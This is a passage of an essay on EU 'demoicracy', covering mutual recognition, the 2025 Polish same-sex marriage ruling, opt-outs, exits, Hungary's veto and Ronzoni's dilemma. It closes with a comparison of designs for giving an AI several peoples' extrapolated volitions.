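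Nicolaïdis calls the arrangement that grew out of this "managed" mutual recognition, because it comes with conditions, covers only some matters and continues under supervision. For example, EU law sets a minimum length for a doctor's basic training, and a doctor who trained in Portugal can then practise in Estonia without retraining, though Estonia does not have to adopt the Portuguese curriculum. Estonia may still check that the doctor speaks the language well enough, and member states warn one another about doctors they have banned.

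Recognition has to be managed because it can reward low standards. Suppose a safety guard adds €50 to the price of a machine, and every people would like all machines to have one. A people that requires the guard loses orders to one that does not, and its own workers use unguarded imports anyway. Each people then gains by dropping the requirement, whatever the others do. An agreed minimum standard prevents this, but setting one requires the joint decision that recognition was supposed to make unnecessary.

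The race to the bottom does not always happen. In 1987 the Court told Germany to admit beers that did not meet its purity law, and most German brewers went on following the law because their customers valued it and could see the difference on the label. Buyers are less likely to know how a factory treats its workers, and less likely to pay more for better treatment if they do. Nicolaïdis acknowledges that the left fears "social dumping" when recognition lets in other countries' market rules, and adds that libertarians similarly fear importing other countries' curbs on free speech. She would harmonise rules only where the differences between them are illegitimate, so the peoples would still have to agree on which differences those are.

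Recognition does not help when the harm itself crosses the border. A people can refuse to recognise its upstream neighbour's pollution standards, but the pollution will still flow down the river into its territory.

### A marriage in Berlin and a register in Warsaw

Peoples find it harder to recognise each other's rules when they disagree about values. In 2018 Jakub Cupriak-Trojan, a citizen of both Poland and Germany, and Mateusz Trojan, a Polish citizen, married in Berlin. They wanted to live in Poland as a married couple, so they asked the Warsaw registry office to transcribe their marriage certificate into the Polish register. The office refused because Polish law does not allow two men to marry. Poland's Supreme Administrative Court eventually asked the EU's court whether the office could refuse.

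On 25 November 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-713/23* (2025) that a member state must recognise a marriage that two EU citizens of the same sex lawfully contracted in another member state while exercising their right to live there. The state may choose the procedure, as long as it does not discriminate against same-sex couples or make recognition excessively difficult. Transcription is the only procedure in Polish law, so Poland must offer it to same-sex couples on the same terms as to everyone else. The ruling does not require Poland to let same-sex couples marry in Poland.

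The reasoning resembles that in Cassis. The couple had lawfully acquired a status in one member state, and losing it when they returned home would discourage them from using their right to move. Public policy or national identity could in principle justify such an obstacle, but the Court rejected both justifications because Poland could keep its own definition of marriage for marriages made in Poland. It also held that the refusal violated the couple's right to respect for private and family life under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. In *Cupriak-Trojan* (2025), Vaigė, a specialist in private international law, sees a "free-market logic" in treating marriages like products that must circulate, though she thinks the case is really about citizens' rights.

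Lawyers disagree about how much Poland has to recognise. In a 2018 case from Romania, the Court had required recognition only to give a husband from outside the EU the right to live there. The 2025 judgment has no such narrow wording, and it mentions problems with health insurance and surnames. Vaigė concludes that the marriage should keep its ordinary legal consequences. Luku (2026), in *C-713/23 Wojewoda Mazowiecki judgment*, also reads the judgment broadly, but thinks a state could use another procedure, such as treating the couple as registered partners, if it did not discriminate. She notes the odd result that a couple might be better off moving to a country with no provision for same-sex couples, which would have to recognise their marriage in full, than to one that offered a partnership with fewer rights. Vaigė doubts that EU law allows such a downgrade.

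### Two sources of values, or one?

The judgment leaves Poland and Germany with different laws on who may marry, and in that sense it preserves two sources of values. But for couples who come home after marrying in Berlin, the German rule prevails. Polish officials now have to act on German law in some cases, which goes further than letting shops sell imported cassis. A registrar has to enter the marriage in the register, and other authorities may have to treat the couple as married.

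Recognition can extend one country's permission to marry into another, but not its prohibition. Two men in Kraków who married while living in Berlin can have their marriage recognised in Poland, whereas the Polish ban cannot end anyone's marriage in Germany. Their neighbours who have always lived in Kraków still cannot marry at home, so Polish law treats two similar couples differently because one has lived abroad. This may increase the pressure to change the law, even though the Court has not required Poland to do so.

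COMECE (2025), which represents the EU's Catholic bishops, objected that the ruling affects matters "at the core of national competences". The Court does sometimes let a national value prevail. In an earlier case, *Sayn-Wittgenstein*, it allowed Austria to remove a noble title from a surname one of its citizens had acquired in Germany. Austria had abolished the nobility to promote equality, and Luku suggests Austria won because the Union also values equality. Poland's refusal, however, conflicted with the Union's ban on discrimination.

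If Luku is right, a people's distinctive value is safest when the other peoples share it. This protects different ways of applying common values, but gives little protection to values the others do not share. A defender of the judgment can reply that demoicracy was never meant to protect such values at the expense of fundamental rights. In Cheneval and Schimmelfennig's account, the peoples all accept human rights before they negotiate, and the two husbands have their own claims as persons. I find this reply convincing as a defence of the result.

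But it means that recognition in this case depends on shared rights that rank above both national laws, so it cannot be a relation between two independent sources of law.

Poles also helped bring about this change, so it is too simple to say that Europe imposed its values on them. Two Poles brought the case, a Polish court referred it to Luxembourg, and on 20 March 2026 the same court ordered the registry to transcribe the certificate. Verfassungsblog's *Rewriting Marriage After Trojan* (2026) argues that Polish courts went beyond the minimum that EU law required. The government then changed the official forms, which had one field for a man and one for a woman, so that registrars could enter any couple.

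Notes from Poland's *Polish court finds regulation allowing foreign same-sex marriage registration unconstitutional* (2026) reports that Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the new forms on 28 July, because they allowed marriages that did not fit the constitution's definition of marriage as a union of a man and a woman. The government refused to comply. It regards the tribunal as improperly constituted, since Polish and European courts have found that some of its judges hold their seats unlawfully. A minister said that 184 couples had had their certificates transcribed by then.

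Poland's regulation on recognising foreign same-sex marriages took effect on 23 August. Registry offices throughout the country can now use it, but the mayor of one town in a conservative region still refuses to, according to Notes from Poland's *Regulation on recognising foreign same-sex marriages comes into force in Poland* (2026). The constitutional dispute is partly about the grammar of a clause which says that marriage, "as a union of a man and a woman", shall enjoy the state's protection. I-CONnect's *The Curious Life of Article 18* explains that some scholars read this as a definition that excludes all other marriages, while others, such as Ewa Łętowska, read it as a minimum that parliament may extend.

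It is not yet clear what rights a Polish marriage certificate gives same-sex couples who married abroad. Kędzior (2026), in *What will Poland's recognition of foreign same-sex marriages mean in practice?*, asked five experts. One, Jakub Jaraczewski, said that the social security and health authorities had promised to treat the couples like other spouses, but that nobody knew whether they could file joint tax returns. Rafał Dorosiński, of the conservative legal group Ordo Iuris, replied that those promises were unlawful and that the government was using a ministerial regulation to get round parliament and the constitution. Parliament passed a bill that would have given same-sex partners some of the rights of spouses, but the president vetoed it.

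The courts, the government, the tribunal and the president all claimed to speak for Polish law, and they disagreed. An outsider who wanted to respect "Poland's values" would have had to choose which of them to follow.

Recognition can also fail because a state does not carry it out. Vaigė reports that the husband in the Romanian case never received his right of residence. In another case, Bulgaria never recognised a girl with two mothers as the daughter of her Bulgarian mother. The Court can tell a state to respect a status acquired elsewhere, but it depends on that state's officials to do so.

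### When one people says no

Recognition lets members keep different laws inside a common system, but a people may not want to join part of that system. Under Cheneval and Schimmelfennig's first principle, each people must consent to changes in the basic rules. If one people refuses, either everyone keeps the old rules, the others adopt the new rules among themselves, or the objector leaves the union.

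Denmark shows how opting out works. In June 1992, 50.7 per cent of Danish voters rejected the Maastricht Treaty, which could not take effect without Denmark. The other governments did not reopen the treaty, but they agreed that Denmark could stay out of the single currency, common defence, parts of cooperation on justice and policing, and any part of the new Union citizenship that might replace national citizenship. The Danes accepted the treaty on those terms in 1993. In 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, two thirds of those voting chose to end the defence opt-out. An opt-out can therefore leave a people free to join later if it changes its mind.

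But a country that stays out of a policy is not always free of it. Denmark kept its own currency but tied it closely to the euro, so its central bank usually follows the European Central Bank's interest rates, although Denmark has no seat on the council that sets them. Nobody forces Denmark to follow, since it could let its currency float, as Sweden does, but floating also has drawbacks for a small economy that trades heavily with the euro area.

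A common court can also read an opt-out more narrowly than the states that negotiated it hoped. When Poland signed the Lisbon Treaty in 2007, it declared that the Charter did not affect a state's right to legislate on family law and public morality. It also joined Britain in a protocol on how courts could use the Charter against them. In 2011 the Court of Justice ruled that this protocol did not exempt either country from the Charter. The marriage judgment later applied the Charter to Poland in the area Poland had wanted to protect.

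Not every refusal leads to an opt-out. French and Dutch voters rejected a European constitution in 2005, and the governments abandoned it but put much of its content into the Lisbon Treaty. Irish voters rejected that treaty in 2008, then approved it in a second referendum after the other members gave assurances on taxation, neutrality and abortion. Each country's veto had the same legal force, but the other governments would probably have been less ready to tell the French to vote again.

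### Going ahead in a smaller group

An opt-out lets one people stay out of a common policy, while enhanced cooperation lets a group of at least nine EU members adopt laws among themselves when the whole Union cannot agree within a reasonable time. The Commission must propose the cooperation, the European Parliament must consent, and the Council must authorise it, usually by qualified majority. Other members may attend the discussions but not vote, and the resulting laws do not bind them. The group must respect their rights and let them join later if they meet the conditions.

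Both devices are forms of differentiated integration, in which some members share a policy and others do not. This avoids having to choose between giving every member a veto and binding every member to the decision. It works best when the policy mostly affects the people who choose it. In 2010, for example, fourteen states agreed on common rules for deciding which country's law governs a cross-border divorce, and the others could carry on much as before.

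The dispute over a European patent was more difficult. Spain and Italy objected to a system based on English, French and German, and the other 25 members went ahead without them. Spain and Italy complained to the Court that the others had used enhanced cooperation to get round their veto. They lost in 2013. The patent does not apply in Spain, but a Spanish company that sells in Germany still has to avoid infringing it there, and may have to read the claims in a foreign language. (Italy later joined.)

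In 2013, eleven EU states won permission to prepare a tax on financial transactions. Under the Commission's proposal, a London bank could have owed the tax on a trade with a bank in Frankfurt. Britain challenged the plan in court, but the judges said the challenge was premature, and the eleven states never adopted the tax. The case shows how difficult it is for a smaller group to design a policy on an activity that can move easily without affecting outsiders. Had the tax applied only to banks in the eleven states, some trading might have moved to London, which would have hurt the states that wanted the tax.

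### Leaving

Article 50 of the EU's treaty lets any member leave in accordance with its own constitution, without the other members' permission. The departing state notifies the European Council and negotiates the terms. If there is no agreement after two years, its membership ends unless all the members agree to extend the deadline. In 2018 the Court ruled that a state may withdraw its notification before it leaves.

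In June 2016, 52 per cent of British voters chose to leave the European Union. The government gave notice in March 2017, and the country left on 31 January 2020, after three extensions and two changes of prime minister. The remaining members neither sent troops nor claimed a right to keep Britain in. Brexit is therefore strong evidence that a people can take back the powers it has delegated, and whether it can is the question that matters most to demoicratic theory.

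How much a country loses by leaving varies. Britain's official budget forecaster estimates that leaving the European Union will make the country about 4 per cent less productive in the long run than if it had stayed. That is a serious loss, but a rich country can bear it and still govern itself. Britain also had the unusual advantages of the Union's second-largest economy, its own currency and its own central bank.

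Greece was in a much weaker position. In July 2015, 61 per cent of Greek voters rejected the terms that the country's creditors offered. The banks had already closed, and leaving the euro would have meant creating a new currency in the middle of a crisis. Just over a week later the government accepted terms at least as strict. The treaty contains no procedure for leaving the euro while remaining in the Union. The Greeks had the same right to leave the Union under Article 50 as the British, but it gave them little bargaining power because everyone knew how much using it would hurt them.

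Even a small people can manage outside a union if it has something to sell and someone to rely on. Greenland, which had about 53,000 people, left the European Community in 1985 after a referendum, while remaining part of the Kingdom of Denmark. It had fish that the Community wanted and financial support from Copenhagen.

Leaving also doesn't guarantee freedom from the Union's rules. Norway, which is outside the Union, applies most single-market law in return for access to the market, but has no vote on that law. Northern Ireland still follows many EU rules on goods to keep its border with Ireland open, although its voters no longer elect members of the European Parliament. Its elected assembly doesn't share in making these rules, but it has some power to object to new ones and votes periodically on whether to keep the arrangement.

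Scotland voted to remain in the EU by 62 per cent to 38, and Northern Ireland by 56 to 44, but both left because the United Kingdom as a whole voted to leave. Article 50 gave the right to withdraw to the member state, with no separate right for the peoples inside it to stay. If the Scots are a people, Brexit upheld self-government for the United Kingdom as a whole while overriding it for Scotland.

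### Removing a member

The right to leave protects a people from the union, but it does not protect the other peoples from a member whose government has stopped being democratic. That government still votes on the union's laws, so citizens of the democratic members live under rules that an autocrat helped make. The EU can suspend a member's votes under Article 7, but only if all the other members first agree that it has seriously and persistently breached the Union's values. Proceedings began against Poland in 2017 and Hungary in 2018, and for years each government promised to protect the other.

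The political theorist Tom Theuns thinks that suspending a state's votes would be wrong in principle, even if it were easier to do. He told Laczó in *Overcoming Membership Fatalism* that his objection relies on the "all-subjected principle", under which everyone subject to a body of law should have an equal part in authorising it. A state that lost its votes under Article 7 would still have to obey EU law, so its citizens would be subject to laws in which they had no say through their government.

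Theuns would rather expel a member that had become plainly autocratic than suspend its votes. He admits that expulsion is the heavier penalty, but denies that a heavier penalty is always harder to justify. A state may imprison a criminal but may not have officials slap him, even though most people would prefer a slap to years in prison. An expelled people loses its vote but is also no longer subject to the common law. Theuns accepts that undemocratic measures might be justified if nothing else could save democracy from a threat to its existence. But he argues that suspending votes does not meet that condition, because expulsion is available in principle.

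His argument exposes a gap in Cheneval and Schimmelfennig's first principle, under which each people alone decides whether to stay. They could answer that their contract is between liberal democracies, so a member that stops being one has broken the condition on which it joined. I think that answer works for the government.

It works less well for the citizens, many of whom may oppose the government but cannot vote against it in a free election. Expulsion would take away their right to live elsewhere in the Union and the protection of its courts when they most need both. Theuns wants the Union to do much more before resorting to expulsion, including supporting opposition parties and independent media where a government has given itself an unfair advantage.

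The treaties do not allow members to be expelled, and changing that would need every member's consent, including that of any government which expected to be the target. In 2021 Theuns and the lawyer Merijn Chamon suggested that the democratic members could instead withdraw together and found a new union. Article 50 would allow this, but it would be an enormous undertaking. The other members could rebuild the Union without Hungary, but it is much less clear that they could do so without Germany or France. The members most able to damage the common system would therefore also be the hardest to remove.

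## Whether a demoicracy can last

A union that cannot expel a strong member needs another way to restrain it. It could let common institutions overrule that member, but institutions strong enough to overrule Germany could also overrule a small member like Malta. In *The European Union as a demoicracy* (2017), the political theorist Miriam Ronzoni doubted that demoicracy offers a third way between these dangers. She thought it would have to move towards either a league of governments or a federation, the two models that Nicolaïdis wanted it to replace.

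### Ronzoni's dilemma

Palomo Hernández (2024) explains Ronzoni's reasoning in *«Demoicracia» y legitimidad democrática en la Unión Europea*. Ronzoni grants that demoicracy has its own values, but denies that they lead to distinct institutions, because people can mean different things by non-domination. People who mainly fear powerful institutions above the states will want governments to cooperate as equals, with little above them, while those who mainly fear that one state will dominate another will want strong legal guarantees and independent bodies to enforce them.

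Suppose that in the union of four peoples, the people of 60 million owns the only deep-water port and threatens to double the port fees unless the other three permit night flights.

1. If each people has the last word on its own affairs, the union cannot stop the largest people from carrying out its threat.
2. If the union has the last word, it can order the largest people to keep the fees down, but it can also give the people of 5 million orders that this people rejects.
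3. Demoicracy promises that no people will dominate another and that no centre will dominate the peoples.
4. It therefore has to weaken one of these promises, and the choice pushes it towards a league or a federation.

The disagreements among demoicratic theorists support Ronzoni. Schütze compares four versions of the theory, including his own, and finds that they agree on little except the right to leave:

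| | Bellamy | Nicolaïdis | Cheneval | Schütze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making common decisions | Consensus | Consensus | Majority | Majority |
| Changing the treaties | All peoples must agree | All peoples must agree | All peoples must agree | A majority of peoples and a majority of Europeans |
| Is there a European people? | No | No | No | One is emerging |
| Leaving | Each people decides alone | Each people decides alone | Each people decides alone | Each people decides alone |

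Schütze is somewhat unfair to Nicolaïdis, who accepts that states may give up vetoes for particular purposes. But in the table, Bellamy and Nicolaïdis are still closer to a league, and Cheneval and Schütze are closer to a federation.

Palomo Hernández agrees with Ronzoni that the problem comes from the idea of domination, and suggests a solution based on the work of the Spanish philosopher José Luis Villacañas, who thinks republicans should ask which kinds of rule are legitimate instead of trying to abolish domination. A community can make rule legitimate by binding itself, at a founding moment, to certain laws and institutions. On this view, several peoples could set up a common authority over some matters and keep others for themselves. This removes the contradiction, but Palomo Hernández concludes that such a theory is no longer an alternative to the older ones.

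The dilemma is less damaging if final authority can be divided. For example, the union might control port fees while each people controls its schools. *Safeguarding, shifting, splitting or sharing?* (2019), an article on popular sovereignty in the EU, separates a people's right to rule from the power of its state. If the two are separable, several peoples can share in the same decision through their own parliaments, without each people having to rule through a single government.

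Ronzoni could reply that someone still has to decide whether a dispute is about port fees or about schools. The EU has not settled who decides. The Court of Justice claims the final say on the limits of EU law, and Germany's Constitutional Court has never fully accepted this. In 2020 the German court declared that the Court of Justice had exceeded its powers in a ruling on the European Central Bank's bond purchases. The bank gave further reasons for the purchases, the German parliament accepted them, and the purchases continued, but neither court gave up its claim.

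### Leaving the balance open

Nicolaïdis would see that outcome as normal. She describes demoicracy as an open-ended process that manages the tension between separate peoples and common power without resolving it. In her view, the peoples need a common power regardless of their number, and sharing more of it does not make them one people. Her definition requires that they be able to take back what they have delegated, but it does not require a final arbiter.

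She admits that demoicracy "may very well be an unstable and temporary equilibrium". When something goes wrong, such as a currency crisis, one camp calls for merging the states' powers, and the merger provokes a backlash that pulls the states apart. She partly blames the public debate about the Union, which supporters and opponents of integration have monopolised. Palomo Hernández cites research which found that politicians and the media do argue in these terms, and adds that ordinary citizens have never heard of demoicracy. That lack of awareness makes demoicracy fragile, because it depends on people wanting it.

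Her admission does not defeat her claim to a third way, because a form of government can be distinct without being permanent. Federations and nation-states have also broken up. But a small people deciding whether to join a union that may turn into a federation needs to know whether it could still leave by then.

### Separating the treaty from the laws

Cheneval and colleagues reply by separating a union's basic rules, which each people can veto, from the laws the union makes under them. They argue that a people that has accepted majority voting on a subject keeps its sovereignty when it loses a vote on that subject, because it consented to the procedure and can leave. If the other peoples find its veto on the basic rules intolerable, they can go ahead without that people.

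This is a good answer to the worry that a union with real power must end its members' sovereignty, and it has worked in practice. When Britain refused to accept new budget rules in December 2011, 25 of the other 26 members put them in a separate treaty, the Fiscal Compact. That treaty could take effect once twelve euro countries had ratified it, so no single signatory could block it. Nicolaïdis, according to Schütze, objected to this way of avoiding unanimity, though it resembles what Cheneval and colleagues recommend.

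The separation works less well if the basic rules contain a lot of ordinary policy. In *Supremacy Rule of Law in the Service of a Depoliticised Democracy* (*European Law Journal*, 2026), Kochenov and Veraldi argue that the EU's rules do. They call the Union a "democracy of means", in which citizens can influence how it pursues its aims but cannot choose them. The treaties fix these aims in advance, above all the single market, and give constitutional rank to much that a national parliament could change by ordinary law.

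Kochenov and Veraldi dismiss demoicratic theory in passing, without argument, as an example of building "castles in the sky". But their account of the treaties is a serious problem for Cheneval. The treaties forbid the European Central Bank to lend directly to governments, for example. If 26 peoples came to think this a mistake, the 27th could keep the ban in force for everyone. Its veto would then protect an economic policy that the other peoples reject, as well as its own right to govern itself.

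Kochenov and Veraldi also think the Union's official descriptions of itself are meaningless. In late 2025 Koen Lenaerts, the president of the Court of Justice, called it "a democratic union of democracies", and Hoeksma welcomed the phrase as the end of a long deadlock over what the EU is. Hoeksma also offers evidence for this description, including the direct election of the European Parliament, the spread of majority voting and the creation of EU citizenship. These developments gave Europeans more say over the Union's laws but did much less to let them change its purposes, which is what Kochenov and Veraldi find missing.

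### A federation that is not a state

Schütze would let a qualified majority of the peoples amend the treaties, together with a majority of Europeans acting through a body such as the European Parliament. He argues that requiring unanimity lets one people impose the status quo on all the rest, which he calls a "tyranny of one". He still accepts that every people must agree before it enters a union and may leave afterwards.

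If each of 27 members independently has a 95 per cent chance of ratifying an amendment, the chance that all of them ratify it is 0.95²⁷, or about 25 per cent. If four fifths of the members were enough, the amendment would have a more than 99 per cent chance of passing. The gap is smaller in practice because governments negotiate beforehand and sometimes hold a second referendum. But they also leave out proposals they know one member will reject, which the calculation does not count.

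Ronzoni might say that Schütze has simply chosen the federation. Schütze would accept the name but deny that it is a defeat. He argues that the older idea of a federation was a union in which each citizen belongs to two peoples with two governments, and that people came to confuse it with a federal state in the nineteenth century. He also thinks Nicolaïdis needs such a union for her own purposes, because mutual recognition in Europe depends on a common legislature that can set minimum standards. Without one, he expects "transnational anarchy". Nicolaïdis accepts the term "federal union" as long as it does not mean a federal state, so she and Schütze disagree more about majorities than about the word.

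Schütze's version depends on an emerging European people, and the evidence for one is mixed. In the European Citizens' Panels, citizens chosen by lot from across the Union discuss its policies as individuals, not as delegates of their peoples. Nicolaïdis has praised the panels as useful for demoicracy, but Palomo Hernández replies that demoicratic theory cannot explain why the Union set them up. Critics also say that the European Commission controls the panels closely and uses them to make itself look legitimate. If so, the panels are poor evidence that a European people is emerging.

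A bigger difficulty is that Schütze leaves a people with exit as its main protection against amendments it hates. That is adequate for a country like Britain, which could bear the consequences of leaving, but much weaker for a country in Greece's position after its 2015 referendum.

### What the creditors required of Greece

By 2010 Greece could no longer borrow at interest rates it could afford, after its government revealed that the budget deficit was much larger than earlier figures had shown. The other euro countries and the International Monetary Fund arranged €110 billion in loans, and more followed in 2012 and 2015. In return, Greek governments cut pensions and public pay, raised taxes, sold state property and, in 2012, lowered the minimum wage by 22 per cent. The economy shrank by about a quarter between 2008 and 2013. The cuts caused part of that fall, though without the loans Greece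 would have had to close its deficit even faster.

The July 2015 agreement reached further into Greek politics. The government had to transfer valuable public assets to a privatisation fund, with a target of €50 billion. It also had to agree draft laws in the relevant fields with the creditors' institutions before showing them to the public or parliament. Two weeks earlier, the European Central Bank had refused to raise its limit on emergency credit for Greek banks, and the government had closed them to stop savers from emptying them. Germany's finance ministry had suggested that Greece might leave the euro temporarily.

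The American Prospect quotes a British campaigner who wrote that "the will of the Greek people was bulldozed" by central elites. It rightly answers that the Greek referendum concerned Greece's obligations to the other peoples of the Union, since a Greek vote could not oblige anyone else to lend. Slovakia refused to contribute to the first loan in 2010, partly because many Slovaks were poorer than the Greeks. If Greek voters had been able to demand Slovak money, they would themselves have exercised arbitrary power.

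Greece also consented, at least formally. Revista IDEES proposes that elected governments should negotiate and consent to agreements in such a union, and that their citizens should endorse them. The Greek parliament approved the terms by a wide margin, and in September voters re-elected the prime minister who had signed them. By that standard, the agreement is hard to call illegitimate.

Republicans have a stricter standard, because they consider the power behind a bargain as well as whether the parties agreed to it. The European Stability Mechanism, the fund that made the 2015 loan, normally decides by unanimity. Even its emergency procedure needs 85 per cent of votes weighted by capital, so Germany, with about 27 per cent, can always block a loan. Greece could also refuse to sign, but its banks were closed and its place in the euro was in doubt, and no rule limited what the creditors could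 ask for. They required the Greek government to get their approval for parliamentary bills. It seems right to call that requirement domination, because the government was in no position to reject it, although refusing to lend or asking for repayment is not domination.

This supports Ronzoni's claim that the consent of equal states does not prevent one from dominating another. But it also suggests that the dilemma is too simple. If the euro area had insured bank deposits jointly, Greek savers would have had less reason to panic, and their government could have negotiated with less fear of a banking collapse. Such insurance needs a strong common fund, but it does not require Brussels to write Greek pension law, so some common powers can protect a people without ruling it. However, other peoples would have to share the risk, and German governments have resisted joint deposit insurance since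 the Commission proposed it in November 2015.

### How Hungary used its veto

In the Greek crisis, a people suffered because others could withhold something it needed. Hungary used the same power to withhold something the other peoples needed. Fossum and colleagues expect demoicracy to produce more such conflicts over time. As countries open up to one another, they need common rules on more subjects, and governments that can veto those rules will do so more often or ask for exemptions.

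After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary repeatedly held up EU decisions that needed every member's agreement. It delayed a ban on Russian oil until the others exempted oil that arrived by pipeline. In December 2022 it blocked an €18 billion loan to Ukraine, and gave way after the others prepared to lend without it. A year later Orbán left the room so that the other 26 leaders could agree to open membership talks with Ukraine, then blocked €50 billion in aid the same night. He accepted the aid seven weeks later.

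Some of these disputes involved Union funds meant for Hungary. The Union was withholding billions of euros over corruption and the independence of Hungary's courts, and the Commission released about €10 billion the day before the summit on Ukraine's membership. It said that Hungary had reformed its courts as required. The European Parliament suspected that the money was released in exchange for Hungary's cooperation at the summit, and it sued the Commission. Whatever the Commission's reasons, a government that can block something the others urgently want can demand something in return, and the veto then protects its bargaining position more than its people's self-government.

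The other governments gradually found ways to act without Hungary. From March 2025 they issued joint statements on Ukraine in the name of 26 members. The Union had frozen about €210 billion of Russian state assets in 2022, under sanctions that every government had to agree to renew every six months. On 12 December 2025 the Council used Article 122, a treaty clause on economic difficulties that requires only a qualified majority, to keep the assets frozen for as long as necessary. Hungary and Slovakia voted against.

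A week later the leaders decided, for the time being, not to use the frozen assets to finance a loan to Ukraine. This time Belgium was the main objector. Most of the assets were at Euroclear, a financial depository in Brussels, and Belgium feared huge liabilities if Russia won a claim in court. The other countries probably had the votes to overrule Belgium, but they were unwilling to impose a risk on it that they would not fully share. Instead, the leaders agreed to borrow €90 billion jointly. Hungary, Slovakia and Czechia allowed this through enhanced cooperation, on condition that the three owed nothing.

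The governments thus treated the two objectors differently for a reason that Bellamy would recognise. Belgium had far more at stake than the others in what happened to Euroclear, while Hungary had no comparable stake in whether its neighbours lent their own money. But the voting rules don't make this distinction, so it depended on the judgement and goodwill of the other governments.

They had not escaped the veto entirely. The loan required a change to the Union's long-term budget rules, and such a change needs unanimity. In February 2026 Hungary withheld its consent because Russian oil had stopped arriving through a pipeline across Ukraine. In April Hungarian voters ended Orbán's sixteen years in office and gave a large majority to Péter Magyar's Tisza party. Hungary dropped its objection to the loan that month, after the oil began to flow again.

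Hungary still has its veto after the election, but a new government now holds it. Magyar had promised better relations with the Union, but he had also opposed a fast track for Ukraine's membership and promised Hungarians a referendum on it. Voters who disliked Orbán evidently shared some of his objections. Other governments have the same veto, and Slovakia's prime minister, Robert Fico, has threatened to use it.

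These episodes fit neither a league nor a federation very well. Hungary's refusal would have ended the matter in a league, while a federation would have let the majority decide. The Union improvised, which looks like the shifting balance that Nicolaïdis describes. But the European Parliament has no vote under Article 122, so citizens' representatives lost their say along with the objecting states. And if a majority can avoid a veto by choosing a different clause, a small people cannot be sure when its own veto will count.

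### Whose veto is it?

Orbán vetoed the aid, though it is convenient to say that Hungary did. His party had a two-thirds majority in parliament, and from 2020 his government used emergency powers to rule partly by decree, so parliament could not make him explain himself.

*Safeguarding, shifting, splitting or sharing?* explains why defenders of national sovereignty value the veto. A minister who can be outvoted can blame the result on other countries, which leaves parliament with no one to hold responsible. A minister with a veto has to answer for every decision. This argument works only if parliament holds ministers to account. In Denmark, ministers seek a mandate from a parliamentary committee before important negotiations in Brussels, so a Danish veto has some claim to represent the Danish people. Where parliament is weak, the government alone decides how to use the veto.

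Cheneval and Schimmelfennig found that the worst failures to meet their standards were inside the member states, and Palomo Hernández concludes from this that a demoicracy can be only as good as its members' democracies. The euro crisis showed an imbalance between national parliaments, since Germany's strengthened its government's position in negotiations and Greece's did not. Germany's Constitutional Court ruled in 2011 that the government needed approval from parliament's budget committee before it made large commitments to rescue funds. German negotiators could therefore say truthfully that parliament would not accept certain terms. The Greek parliament passed long bills within days to meet deadlines that the creditors had set.

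Many of the Union's democratic defects would therefore remain under either of Ronzoni's alternatives. A league would leave weak parliaments as they are, while a federation could try to repair them. Schütze suggests a clause like the one in the United States Constitution that guarantees every state a republican form of government. This clause would replace the present procedure against members that breach the Union's values, which a single ally of the accused member can block. But a central institution would then decide whether a people's democracy was good enough, and a hostile majority could misuse that power. It is safer for national parliaments to copy Denmark's, which they can do without the Union's permission.

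### Membership without a veto

Hungary's conduct has made governments wary of admitting more members with the same veto power. Montenegro and Albania hope to join within a few years, and Ukraine and Moldova want to follow. If eight more countries joined and every member again had a 95 per cent chance of agreeing to a proposal, the chance of unanimity would fall from 25 to 17 per cent. In late 2025 EU officials and diplomats discussed letting new members in without a full veto until the Union had changed its rules. Some candidates' leaders seemed willing, including Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama.

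New members that joined without a veto would lose a limited amount of power, because the Council already decides most laws by qualified majority and they would vote on those like everyone else. But on tax and foreign policy, they would have less power than existing members of similar size. Montenegro, which has roughly as many people as Malta, would have to apply a common tax rule it disliked, even though Malta could block one.

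This would breach Cheneval and Schimmelfennig's principle that a right given to one member people belongs to all. Montenegro would still keep part of what makes a people sovereign in their theory, as long as it could veto treaty changes and could leave. Montenegrins might also vote for these terms in a referendum. But for Nicolaïdis, a bargain has moral weight only if the procedure has offset the parties' differences in power, and a country that has waited years to join has little power to refuse.

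Temporary inequality is easier to defend. When ten countries joined the European Union in 2004, the older members could keep out workers from eight of them for up to seven years, and everyone knew when the restriction would end. Making new members wait, say, seven years for a veto would be similar. The Union could also treat all members equally by abolishing the veto for each of them on the same subjects.

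If a restriction on Montenegro lasts until the Union reforms itself, any present member could keep the country in a lower class of membership by refusing to give up its own veto. The treaties let governments move a subject from unanimity to majority voting only if they all agree and no national parliament objects.

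## Giving one AI several extrapolation bases

EU governments have found it very hard to take a veto away from a state. The people who first gave an AI an extrapolation base would face a similar difficulty, because their choice would largely decide who could change the design later. Nobody seems to have published a proposal that applies demoicracy to extrapolated volition, so anyone comparing the possible designs has to assemble them from two largely separate literatures.

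### Four designs

An AI that served the union of four peoples, with 60, 25, 10 and 5 million members, could draw on them in at least four ways:

| Design | What goes in | What the AI computes | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled base | 100 million individuals, with no record of their peoples | One extrapolation, in which anyone may influence anyone | One set of actions, wherever extrapolated wishes strongly agree |
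| Separate bases | Four groups of individuals | Four extrapolations, then a joint decision on shared matters only | Four sets of domestic policies and one set of common ones |
| Pool with vetoes | 100 million individuals and a list of who belongs to which people | One extrapolation of everyone, then a yes or no from each people | The pooled result if all four accept it, and otherwise a fallback |
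| One AI per people | Four groups of individuals, each with its own machine | Four extrapolations, then bargaining between four AIs | Whatever the AIs agree on, and separate action where they don't |

The designs can treat the same opinions differently. Suppose that after everyone has reflected, 97 million people want all schools to teach in one language. The 3 million who object all belong to the smallest people, where they are a majority. An AI with a pooled base might well go ahead, unless the objections were strong enough to outweigh such wide support. If the pool included vetoes, the AI would not go ahead. With separate bases, the AI would first have to determine whether the language of schools is a shared matter. If it is not, the smallest people would keep its own schools while the other three adopted the common language. With one AI per people, the smallest people could also refuse,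 but it might suffer for refusing if the largest people's AI controlled the only deep-water port.

Arbital describes a design like the pool with vetoes, except that the AI's contributors hold the veto instead of distinct peoples. The AI first extrapolates everyone alive. It then separately extrapolates those who contributed to building it, weighted by their contribution, and uses their extrapolated wishes to accept or reject the result, but not to amend it. If they reject it, the AI tries again, leaving out the parts of people's volitions that would ignore everyone else if given unchecked power. If the contributors reject that too, the AI shuts down.

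With many peoples, deadlock becomes likely. If each of 200 peoples independently had a 99 per cent chance of accepting the pooled result, the chance that all of them accepted would be about 13 per cent. With 7,000 peoples, roughly the number of living languages, even a 99.9 per cent chance for each would leave less than one chance in a thousand that all accepted.

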